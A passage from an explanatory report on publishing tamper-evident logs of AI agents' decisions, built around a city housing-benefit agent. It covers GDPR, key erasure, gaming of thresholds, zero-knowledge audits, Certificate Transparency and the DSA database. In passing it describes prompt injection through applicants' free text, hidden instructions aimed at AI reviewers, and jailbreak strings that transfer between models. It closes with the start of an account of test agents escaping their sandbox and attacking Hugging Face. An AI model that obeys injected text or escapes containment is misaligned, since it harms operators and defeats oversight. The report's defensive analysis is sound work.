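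Whether a commitment is personal data may depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026) explains how the Board applied this ruling in its draft guidelines, which were open for comment until 30 October 2026. The commitment to entry 48,213 would be personal data for the city, which can open it, but perhaps not for a newspaper, which can't. According to Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026), the draft makes a contractor acting on a client's instructions adopt the client's perspective, so the commitment would also be personal data for a contractor that runs the log for the city.

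Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) also summarises the draft's three tests for anonymous data. No record may have a unique combination of values, nobody may be able to link two records about the same person, and nobody may be able to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person. The weekly list of refusals might pass the first test, because three entries share the same values, but it would fail the third, because the neighbour could work out that the family's income was over the limit. Data that fail a test are not automatically personal, but the city would have to assess them further.

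The draft allows some risk of identification, as long as it is insignificant in practice. The assessment has to allow for foreseeable technology, and Mondaq notes that the Board expects AI agents to make identification quicker and cheaper. This condition is demanding for a permanent log because the data can't be taken down from a blockchain, whereas a city that posts a dataset on its website can at least remove it if somebody finds a way to identify people in it.

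### Separate keys and how to destroy them

The design of Agent Flight Recorder is close to what the Board recommends, since it can keep the encrypted contents of each event off the chain. The keys come from a standard function called HKDF, which turns a secret and a label into a new key and always gives the same key for the same two inputs. Bindschaedler and colleagues apply it twice. They call a batch of events an "epoch", typically 100 events in their tests:

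epoch key = HKDF(master secret, epoch number)

event key = HKDF(epoch key, event number)

If the city recorded one event per claim, a tribunal hearing the claimant's appeal would receive one event key and could decrypt her entry. The tribunal could not derive the epoch key from that event key, so it could not decrypt the other 99 entries in the batch.

This protection fails if somebody forces the city to hand over the epoch key. A prosecutor who obtained it by court order could compute all 100 event keys and read the files of 99 people unrelated to the case. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme provides selective disclosure only when the parties cooperate. As a future improvement, they suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let an operator prove that an event complied with a policy without decrypting it for anyone. Until then, a court that wants one entry should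 order the release of only that entry's event key.

The hierarchy also complicates erasure. Suppose the claimant wins her appeal, the retention period ends and she asks the city to erase her entry. Deleting her event key would achieve nothing, because the city could compute it again from the epoch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the operator has to destroy or re-wrap the epoch key. If the city destroyed it, 99 other entries would become unreadable, so the city would first have to save their event keys separately. Anyone with the master secret could also compute the epoch key again, so the city would have to retire the master secret too, along with every key derived from it that the city still needs.

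A simpler design would give each entry its own random key instead of deriving the keys from one secret. Deriving keys saves storage, but storing 100,000 keys of 32 bytes each takes only 3.2 megabytes a year. With random keys, the city could erase one entry by deleting its key, and a court could not open the other entries by ordering the city to hand over a batch key. But the city would have to guard a list of keys instead of a single secret.

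Destroying a key works only if every copy is destroyed, including those in backups and those that auditors have received, and nobody can prove that none survives. The city must also destroy the random value in the commitment, which is easiest if that value is stored inside the encrypted contents. If the city sealed the entry with a plain hash, an outsider could still test guesses against the hash after every key was destroyed. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and what people can still link through the remaining metadata.

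The seals survive erasure because the Merkle tree contains hashes of the entries, not the entries themselves. Other claimants' inclusion proofs still work, and the log still shows that entry 48,213 existed. But a city could use erasure to destroy embarrassing evidence and cite privacy as the reason. To guard against this, the log should record each erasure as a new entry with the date and legal ground, and the public auditor should hold a second copy of each key until the time for appeals has passed. The claimant can keep a copy of her own entry for as long as she likes.

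### Correcting an entry that nobody can change

Rectification is easier than erasure because the city can add a correction that points back to the original entry. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a log of what agents have authority to do, which people can correct only by adding to it. The log stores sensitive values as commitments, so an operator can reveal them later without keeping large amounts of personal data in the log. Mandato is still being built, and Racioppi reports no test results.

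Suppose the register listed three people in the claimant's household when there were four. A correction helps her only if readers see it, so a search for her claim should return the correction with the original. If the original is readable in a public log, the wrong number will stay in public view. If the log contains only a commitment, the city can restrict the old version to the tribunal.

The city should keep the old version while the case is open. The agent wrongly assumed that the household had three members, and the claimant needs a record of that assumption to show why the refusal was wrong. The city can correct the household size in its files and preserve the record of what the agent assumed as evidence.

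### What remains visible

Encrypting a record's contents leaves other information readable. In Agent Flight Recorder, the sealed record of an event still shows the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity. These records do not go on the blockchain, but anyone who receives one to check a proof can read these details. In the city's case, the tool's name would often reveal the outcome, because an approval leads to a call to the payment system and a refusal to a call to the print shop.

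The time of a decision can help identify the claimant. If the city works through 100,000 claims in 250 eight-hour days, it makes 400 decisions a day, or fewer than one a minute. Someone who saw a message from the city arrive on a claimant's phone at 10:32 could probably find her entry from the time alone. A long pause before the decision also suggests that an officer had to look at it.

Withholding information can also reveal it. Otroshi Shahreza asked models whether another person in the records had a mental-health diagnosis. One of them, Qwen3 32B, refused to answer for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. It had checked the diagnosis in its reasoning before refusing, so a refusal usually meant that the person had one. Similarly, a city that left the reason blank only in medical cases would reveal which cases were medical, so it should withhold the same fields from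 every entry.

The city can hide the exact times by publishing each day's entries in random order with only the date, and keeping the exact time inside the sealed contents. Hiding the number of entries is harder. Dummy entries would disguise the volume, but the check for missing decisions described earlier relies on a public list in which every numbered application has an outcome, and an outsider can't tell a dummy from a suppressed refusal. The count reveals almost nothing about any one person in a city with 400 decisions a day, but neighbours in a village with two claims a month may be able to identify both claimants. A small municipality would therefore do better to share a log with several others.

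## What publication gives to attackers, competitors and people gaming the system

Even a log with no personal data can help people the city does not want to help. A forger might want to know how the agent checks payslips, a software company might want to copy the agent, and a claimant just over the income limit might want to know exactly where the limit is. How much each gains depends on which parts of the log the city publishes.

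### What each published item gives away

The model's weights are the riskiest item to publish because the city can never take them back. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. An attacker with the weights of benefit agent 3.2 could test forged applications on his own computer as often as he liked, and the failed attempts would not appear in the city's log. Attacks developed on one model can also work on others. In July 2023 Zou and co-authors used open models to find strings of text that got past the safety training of several closed models, including ChatGPT. Replacing version 3.2 with a secret version 3.3 might therefore not protect the city for long. The city could publish a hash of the weights without these risks, because a hash can't be run as a model.

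Inputs and tool records can expose the city's computer systems. The agent's query to the population register might include the server's address, the account name and the access key. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database that DeepSeek had accidentally left unprotected, with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories, secret keys and details of internal systems. A city that published its raw tool records would be releasing the same kind of information deliberately. The city can replace a leaked key within minutes, but rearranging its servers takes much longer. The recorder should remove keys before it seals an entry, because nobody can remove them afterwards without breaking the hash.

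Reasoning traces are useful to competitors, who can train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. In 2025 Muennighoff and co-authors made an open model much better at competition maths by training it on only 1,000 questions with traces from a Google model. The city's agent would write 100 times as many traces a year. OpenAI named competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the traces of o1. Distillation mainly harms the model's provider, since a city loses nothing if a neighbouring city copies its benefit agent. But the provider can respond by charging the city more or forbidding publication in the contract.

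Free text can also affect language models that read it, because they do not reliably distinguish text to process from instructions to follow. An applicant could add a sentence to her form telling any AI system that reads the log to report no irregularities. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei* reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. An auditor who uses a language model to search 100,000 entries should therefore treat every form, payslip and trace as untrusted, and give the model no power to change anything. The city can reduce the risk for other readers by publishing structured fields instead of free text.

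### Claims at €1,499

Published rules and thresholds cause a different problem, because people can take advantage of them without breaking any law. Suppose rule 7 sets an income limit of €1,500 a month for a person living alone. Some people who earn €1,550 will ask their employer to delay some overtime pay until the city has decided their claim, and the city will receive an unusually large number of claims with incomes just below the limit.

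*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) defines gaming as the use of methods that are not dishonest or against the rules but give someone an unintended advantage. A forged payslip would therefore be fraud, not gaming. In the paper's example, a school admits children according to the number of books at home, because studies have linked that number to success at school. Parents who know this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

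They model the situation as a game with two players. The first, called Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The second, called Contestant, sees the rule and may alter his data at a cost, which he does only if he gains more than he spends. Their payoffs are:

Jury's payoff = share of people for whom the decision is right, judged by their original data

Contestant's payoff = value of the outcome − cost of altering the data

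Suppose the benefit is worth €300 and each euro of income that a claimant shifts costs her €3 in trouble and delayed pay. She will shift up to €99, which costs €297, but not €100, which would use up the whole benefit. Jury can predict this and publish a lower limit (all values are invented):

| Published limit | Highest true income that gets the benefit | Eligible people who have to shift income |
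|---|---|---|
| €1,500 | €1,599 | None |
| €1,401 | €1,500 | Everyone who earns €1,402 to €1,500 |

With the lower limit, every decision is correct for the claimant's true income, even though many claimants have altered their figures. Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule from examples for a class of cost functions that includes this one. For cost functions in general, finding such a rule is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. They also tested the approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard method even when spammers did only a little gaming.

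But the lower limit makes eligible people pay for other people's gaming. Somebody who earns €1,500 now has to spend €297 to get €300. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines the "social burden" as the average cost that deserving people must bear to qualify. Here it is €150 for those who earn between €1,402 and €1,500, if their incomes are evenly spread. The paper proves that for a broad class of cost functions, any gain in the institution's accuracy increases this burden, and finds that it can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. An office worker with a friendly employer could probably shift some overtime, but an agency cleaner might not be able to and would then lose a benefit she is entitled to.

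A city usually can't change a limit set by law, but it could make shifting more expensive, for example by averaging pay over 12 months instead of three. If each shifted euro cost a claimant €30, nobody would shift more than €9. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) criticises most earlier models for assuming that everyone knows which details people can alter and at what cost. It also points out that measures against gaming can change those costs over time. If the city examined a year of payslips, for instance, more people might ask for part of their wages in cash.

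Keeping the limit secret would not work for long. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from outcomes. A public log would make the limit easy to infer. If it showed the outcomes for 1,000 single claimants with incomes spread evenly between €1,450 and €1,550, neighbouring incomes would be 10 cents apart, and anyone could see where approvals stopped. People also need to know the limit to decide whether to apply.

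### Responses that are not gaming

The city should welcome some of the changes people make in response to a rule. Hardt and colleagues judge every decision by the person's original data, and *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) likewise assumes that altering the data leaves a person's real qualifications unchanged. That paper also cites research on changes that do improve them, as when a child reads the books.

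Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming only when four conditions hold together. The measured feature must be a loose substitute for what the decision-maker wants to know, people must be able to change it, the change must be worth its cost, and it must make them look more eligible than they are. Claimants might respond to the city's published rules in several ways:

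| What claimants learn | How they respond | Is it gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is €1,500 | They delay overtime pay | Yes, because their real earnings are the same |
| The agent overlooks back pay unless the payslip lists it separately | They ask for a clearer payslip | No, they prevent an error |
| The agent accepts only registered tenancies | They get the landlord to register | No, they do what the rule is meant to encourage |
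| The limit is €1,500 | They work fewer hours | No, their income really is lower |

The city may dislike the last response as much as the first, but it occurs because the benefit stops abruptly at €1,500. Reducing the payment gradually as income rises would be a better remedy than hiding the limit.

The case for secrecy is stronger for enforcement rules. Suppose the agent sends a claim to a fraud investigator whenever the applicant's income fell by more than 20% in the month before the claim. This rule meets all four conditions. Honest claimants don't need to know the figure, but if cheats knew it, they would report a fall of 19%.

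### Secrecy that protects the operator

Operators also have selfish reasons for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg analyse these as a principal-agent problem, a term from economics for what can go wrong when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) who cannot easily observe its work. In the benefit case, the principal is the public and the agent is the city, not its software.

Such an agent may put too little effort into quality, or concentrate on avoiding the mistakes people are likely to notice. A payment to a rich applicant could end up in the newspapers, while many people the city wrongly refuses never complain. The city therefore has an incentive to tolerate many wrong refusals to avoid a few wrong payments, and to warn that publishing anything about the system would help cheats. Automation does not remove this incentive, because officials still choose the data, the thresholds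 and the supplier. Cofone and Strandburg cite Amazon's software for screening CVs, which learned to disadvantage women from the company's own hiring records.

They also doubt many of the trade secrecy claims that public bodies make. The usual justification for trade secrecy is that a company won't invest in a new product if rivals can copy it freely. But a city that builds its own agent has no rivals, and one that commissions an agent has already paid for development through the contract. The argument is stronger when the city buys a finished product that the supplier also sells to others. New York City officials have cited both trade secrecy and gaming to justify keeping parts of the city's school-admissions lottery from parents.

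As a first step, Cofone and Strandburg would have operators publish error rates, which reveal nothing that a cheat or a competitor could use. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 4% of eligible people with steady salaries and 12% of eligible people with seasonal work (invented figures). Under their proposal, a gap like this creates a presumption that the city has to disclose more, unless it can justify the difference. They see the gap as a reason to investigate, not as proof of illegal discrimination. Before anyone can calculate an error rate, somebody has to establish the right answer for a sample of claims. The public auditor would be a better choice for this than the city, which has the same incentive to be lenient when it checks its own decisions.

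Openness can also make a system safer. Cryptographers have assumed since the 19th century that a secure system must withstand an attacker who knows everything about it except the key. In Certificate Transparency, an outsider discovered the flipped bit by recomputing DigiCert's published root. Cofone and Strandburg cite a finding by Wang and co-authors that transparency may improve a model's predictions despite gaming. Inspection helps most when the operator can fix what the inspectors find. Programmers can usually fix a fault in the sealing software within days, but nobody yet knows how to make a language model reliably ignore instructions hidden in a document. The argument for openness is therefore much stronger for the log's software than for the agent's weights.

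### What an affected person is owed

European law already limits how far an operator can use secrecy against the person concerned. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it relied on trade secrecy, but it did tell her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested very good credit.

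An Austrian court ruled that this was insufficient, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the agency had done enough. CK went back to court. An expert the court appointed said she should receive, among other things, her data, the mathematical formula and the value the agency had given her for each factor. He also wanted her to receive a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the agency was telling the truth.

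The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that a machine made alone. The operator must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, however complex they are. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not use either to contest the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much different personal data would have changed the result.

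For claim 48,213, the city could write: "We counted €900 of back pay as income. Without it, your average would have been €2,310 and we would have approved your claim." That is far more useful to the claimant than the agent's weights, and more informative than "income above the limit". But because the requirement includes the word "actually", even a clear letter may fall short if it relies on a stated reason that does not match what led to the agent's decision. The Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the score it had sent CK and the assessment that led to the refusal.

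The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court ruled that a country cannot settle the question in advance. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the case, the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

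### Later release and smaller audiences

The Court's solution gives some information to a judge but not to the other side. A decision log can apply the same idea to each item, and it can also vary the time of release. One possible arrangement for the city would be:

| Item | Public | Claimant | Auditor or tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals, income limits and error rates | At once | At once | At once |
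| Thresholds for fraud checks | After the city replaces them | After the city replaces them | At once |
| Reasoning traces | No | Her own, without other people's data | On request |
| Weights | Hash only | Hash only | On a secure machine |
| Access keys | Never | Never | Never |

Each arrangement has weak points. An auditor's copy can leak, and a confidentiality agreement only lets the victim seek damages afterwards. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a lawsuit by TargetSmart, an American firm that supplies voter data to Democratic campaigns. The firm had shown its source code and client information to a supposed investor under such an agreement. According to TargetSmart, the investor was working for its main competitor and passed the information on.

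Delayed publication becomes permanent secrecy if nobody remembers to release the records. Stephen Smith, an American judge who handles requests for electronic surveillance, has described how this happens when courts forget sealed orders. A log can reduce this risk by publishing each record's release date at the start, so that anyone can see which records are overdue.

Bamberger and colleagues see zero-knowledge proofs, like the one in the redesigned visa lottery, as a way to prove claims without revealing too much.

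### Proving that secret orders were followed

Judge Smith's complaint led to one of the most detailed designs of this kind. American courts can order technology companies to hand over a user's data, and they often seal the order so that the suspect does not find out. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement agencies, involving 57,392 accounts. Smith proposed a public cover sheet for every sealed order. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a cryptographic version, which MIT News calls AUDIT. It works as follows:

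1. A judge issues an order and posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The law enforcement agency sends its request to the company. It posts a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request is compatible with the order.
3. The company hands over the data and posts its own commitment, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
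4. When the seal expires, the judge opens the first commitment, and anyone can check that the document is the original.

If pointing to a particular order might warn a suspect, the agency can prove instead that its request matches one of the last 1,000 orders, without revealing which. Frankle and colleagues built proofs that two commitments contain the same text, such as the same email address, and measured them on a computer with 16 processor cores:

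| Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Storing one proof | 287 bytes, plus the commitments |
| Making one proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking a match with one known order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 orders | 338 milliseconds |
| Storing the files needed to make every type of proof | About 1 gigabyte |

Courts can also publish totals without revealing any one judge's figures. Each judge splits her number of orders into 12 random-looking parts and sends one to each of 12 regional appeals courts. With only three parts, a judge who issued seven orders might send 52, 31 and −76, which add up to seven. Each appeals court adds up the parts it receives from all the judges, and the 12 sums add up to the national total. The individual figures stay secret as long as at least one of the 12 courts keeps its parts secret. Adding the figures of 1,000 simulated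 judges took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had issued more than a certain number of orders took tens of minutes for large groups. Small municipalities could use the same method to publish a combined total of refusals.

The public still has to trust the participants and the setup of the proof system. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can ensure that the ledger matches events. In their design, the company can report an agency that sends a different request from the one it committed to, and the agency can report a company that posts nothing. But if the two collude, they can leave the ledger empty or post false records that agree, and a judge might notice only if the data later became evidence at a trial. The design also assumes that the courts follow the procedure. The proof system needs secret random values at the start, and anyone who kept them could create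 false proofs that pass verification. Several institutions would therefore create the values together, which is safe if at least one of them behaves honestly and destroys its share.

The benefit case lacks most of this mutual checking, because one city writes the rule, makes the decision and keeps the log. The population register and the print shop would have to post their own commitments to restore some of it.

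### Proving that records obey a secret rule

Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, considered a harder case, where the rule is also secret. They were responding to the growth of classified law in the United States after the attacks of September 2001. In their proposal, an authority commits to its records and rules, then publishes zero-knowledge proofs that the records obey the rules. The authority cannot back-date records and must account for deletions. In one variant, it must also pay a fee when a record shows a violation, though the record stays private. The system could run on Ethereum. Both researchers also worked on the court design, the one whose performance has been measured.

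The city could use this method for its fraud checks. It would commit to the 20% threshold on 1 January and, for each claim, publish a proof that it had applied the threshold correctly. If these proofs were similar in size and computing time to the ones Frankle and colleagues tested, a year's 100,000 proofs would occupy about 29 megabytes. One computer would need about six days to make them at five seconds each, or about 139 days at two minutes each. This is feasible only because the rule is a short program and not a language model.

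A valid proof, like procedural regularity in general, does not make the rule acceptable. If the rule sent everyone born abroad to an investigator, every proof would still be valid, so somebody outside the city government would have to read the rule. If the public auditor read it in confidence and published only a verdict, the public would have to trust the auditor's judgement.

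## Whether public logs have led to correction and sanction

A public log leads to a correction or a sanction only if someone reads it, finds a fault, can prove it to others and can impose a consequence on the operator. If a city publishes 100,000 entries and nobody reads them, a mistaken refusal of a claim stands. It also stands if a reader suspects that the agent miscounted the claimant's back pay but has no payslips to prove it, or has the payslips but no tribunal to take them to.

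### How Symantec lost the browsers' trust

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, is the clearest success. In September 2015 Google learned from the logs that Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec investigated and reported that its staff had created 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Google then found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec looked again and on 12 October announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered.

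At the time, Chrome required logging only for "extended validation" certificates, so most of Symantec's certificates could stay out of the logs. For extended validation, the authority also checks the legal identity of the site's owner. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public list of the company's faults, the testing had gone on since April 2009. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016.

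This requirement made the next discovery possible. On 19 January 2017, Andrew Ayer, who later found the flipped bit in DigiCert's log, posted the results of a search for suspicious certificates. *Symantec*, a bug report by Wilson in Mozilla's public tracker, reproduces his message. Ayer had found four certificates for example.com, dated 14 July 2016, and had asked the domain's owner, ICANN, whether it had authorised them. It had not. Other certificates gave "test" as both the organisation's name and its location in Korea. The example.com certificates had already been revoked, but revocation does not remove a certificate from the log, so the evidence was still there six months later.

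The problem was traced to CrossCert, a Korean company that Symantec allowed to issue certificates in its name. Mozilla lists 127 confirmed cases of wrongly issued certificates. In some of them, CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's software. Symantec had private logs of these overrides but no process for reviewing them. An outsider noticed the problem while reading a public log.

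Symantec had relied on yearly audits to supervise its partners. CrossCert had reduced the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec did not notice until 2017.

The sanction took almost two years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 January 2017 | Ayer posts his findings |
| 21 April 2017 | Mozilla updates its list of faults after Symantec replies |
| End of July 2017 | Browser makers and other specialists agree on a plan |
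| 1 December 2017 | DigiCert takes over the issuing of new certificates |
| About 17 April 2018 | Chrome 66 stops accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 |
| About 23 October 2018 | Chrome 70 stops accepting the rest, apart from a few exceptions |

Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) gives the planned 2018 dates and says that a pattern of problems over several years had destroyed the Chrome team's confidence in Symantec. Mozilla planned similar steps for Firefox. The delay gave website owners time to replace their certificates, since an immediate ban would have made their sites unreachable because of Symantec's faults. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert instead of building a new system.

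Mozilla's procedure came close to what Bovens means by accountability. Mozilla listed each alleged fault, followed by Symantec's reply and Mozilla's own conclusion. In *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*, Markham (2017) announced that Mozilla had struck out three of the allegations for lack of evidence.

Several conditions helped the logs lead to correction and sanction. The rule was easy to check, because a domain's owner either asked for the certificate or didn't. Google wanted to protect its own domains, and Ayer ran a monitoring service, so both had reasons to read the logs. Browser makers could impose a severe penalty without going to court. The logs also contained the certificates themselves, not only hashes of them, so Ayer could search for the word "test".

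The public logs showed which certificates existed, but the overridden warnings and the narrow audits emerged only when browser makers and volunteers questioned Symantec. The procedure would look odd in a court, because Google was an injured party, an investigator and a judge, and according to Mozilla it also ran its own certificate authority under Symantec's. Publishing Symantec's replies partly made up for this.

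A benefit claimant can't reject the city's refusal the way a browser can reject a certificate, so she needs a tribunal that can overturn the decision.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The closest thing to a public decision log is a public database that the European Commission runs under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. A platform that removes a post, suspends an account or otherwise restricts content must normally send the user a "statement of reasons". Since September 2023, platforms have also had to submit these statements to the database.

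In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days. That is about 245 a second, or as many decisions every seven minutes as the invented city makes in a year. Platforms labelled 43% of the decisions as fully automated. Most of the decisions have little to do with free speech. Maynard notes in *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly* that a few marketplaces account for most of the volume and that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

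The fields in each entry cover:

- the restriction, such as removing the content or disabling access to it
- the ground, which is either a law or the platform's own terms
- the category of violation and the date of the decision
- whether software detected the content, and whether software made the decision
- what prompted the decision, such as a user's complaint or the platform's own search
- a short explanation in free text

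The fields do not include a model version or the content itself. An equivalent entry for claim 48,213 would show that the city's software refused a housing benefit on 14 April under the income rules. Nobody could tell from it that the agent had counted €900 of back pay.

#### Vague reasons

The reasons are often vague. On the Commission's front page, the most commonly reported violation is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and "Other restriction" is among the three most common restrictions. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, 2024) analysed 131 million statements from November 2023, soon after the database opened. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) summarises this and other early studies, which found that platforms mostly cited their terms of service without naming the clause and seldom filled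 in the optional fields that would have given context. Later studies found the same problems a year after the launch.

A user who receives such a statement knows what happened but may not know what to dispute. A reason such as "income above the limit" is more informative because it at least gives the claimant a figure to check.

#### Entries that don't match the platforms' own reports

Large platforms must also publish regular reports with totals. The Commission introduced standard templates for these reports in July 2025, which made it practical to compare them with the database by computer. Trujillo and colleagues made this comparison for eight large social media platforms, using all 630 million statements the platforms submitted for the second half of 2025.

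They compared, among other things, how often each platform had acted on its own initiative to enforce its terms. The two counts should be the same:

| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
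| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

YouTube reported about 176 times as many actions as the database shows. Its separately reported figures for advertisements differed from the database by less than 2%, so the company can evidently produce closely matching counts.

Different labels may explain some of the gaps. Snapchat's entries attribute about 1.76 million actions to notices from users and others, while its report attributes 2,961, possibly because the company counted the same actions under different headings. But different labels can't explain a gap of 19 million.

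Some platforms also submitted entries late, although the law requires them to do so "without undue delay". X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay between decision and entry was 30.9 days. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days and had a median delay of 17.6 days. LinkedIn and Snapchat generally submitted entries on the same day, but they also had some of the largest gaps in their counts, so prompt submission is not evidence that a platform's record is complete.

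The share of automated decisions is doubtful too. X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual, although it often acted almost immediately. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled no database entries as fully automated. The Commission's figure of 43% therefore reflects how platforms describe themselves. In its reporting, YouTube gave the "recall" of its automated moderation, meaning the share of violations that the software catches, as 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertisements. The first figure looks like a mistake or the result of an unusual definition.

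These comparisons can prove less than Ayer's. When he found a suspicious certificate, he could ask the domain's owner, who had no reason to protect Symantec. Trujillo and colleagues compared two records that the same company wrote. If the records disagree, at least one is wrong, but nobody outside the company can tell which. Even when the records match, the company may have left the same decisions out of both.

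Users have the independent evidence, because they receive the statements themselves. The database entries contain no personal data, and outsiders can't connect them with particular posts or accounts. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that a user, who has the best reason to check that her own decision is in the database, cannot readily do so. The platform could remedy this by putting a cryptographic commitment in the entry and sending her the secret value with her statement. She could then find her entry, and nobody else could link it to her.

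#### Tampering

Although public, the database is not tamper-evident. It lacks the signed Merkle roots and consistency proofs of Certificate Transparency, so readers have to trust the Commission not to change entries and the platforms to submit true ones. Researchers who download the data can detect changes by comparing their copies with later ones, but only for the periods that somebody happened to save. There is no sign that anyone has altered entries after submission, and for now missing and vague entries are a much bigger problem.

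#### Fines and reversals

The Commission can fine platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, but it is hard to find a sanction that was based on the database. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned the platform's paid verification marks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. Trujillo and colleagues mention several other formal proceedings over alleged transparency failures, so the database may still be used as evidence.

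Many users have had moderation decisions corrected, though not through public logs. Creatives Unite's *DSA* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in two years. Users can also take disputes to independent bodies outside the courts. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. The 52% is not an error rate for moderation in general, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they will win.

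A user can bring such a complaint without the public copy, because the platform has told her about the decision. The reviewer, however, often lacks the content behind the decision. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the content it needs for an independent review. In claim 48,213, the equivalent would be giving the tribunal the refusal letter without the payslips.

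### Registers of public-sector algorithms

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the Dutch Algorithm Register describe the software that public bodies use, including its purpose, its data and the part people play in decisions. These government registers are less detailed than a decision log because they don't record individual decisions. In such a register, the city would have one record for its benefit agent and none for claim 48,213. The claimant could learn that the agent averages three payslips, but not what it did with hers.

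The UK published its standard in November 2021 and announced in February 2024 that it would become compulsory for central government departments. In November 2024 the *Guardian* reported that no department had registered a system since that announcement. The government published a batch of new records within weeks, though it may already have been preparing them. By January 2025 there were only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

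The Dutch register opened in December 2022 and contained several hundred algorithms by the end of 2024, but many systems were missing. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had named 433 AI systems in a survey, and only 5% of these were in the register. Some of the others were experiments, which may explain their absence. The auditors had the authority to ask each organisation for a list, so they could measure a gap that the public could not have measured from the register alone.

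There is little evidence that anyone has used a register to overturn a decision. One of the most important British findings about a benefit algorithm came from a freedom-of-information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. It obtained an internal analysis of a model that the Department for Work and Pensions used to select claims for fraud checks. The analysis had found differences in how the model treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality, the *Guardian* reported in December 2024. People can use a register to learn which systems exist and then request the test results, which a claimant or her lawyer could use as evidence.

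### What records revealed about the Hugging Face attack

Two agent incidents in 2026 tested the usefulness of private records. In the better documented one, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No public log recorded what the agents did, so investigators had to work from records that several companies held.

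#### Two companies with matching evidence

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of its investigation. The company recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July from logs that the agents had left on an outside computing service, and matched them with its own platform's logs.

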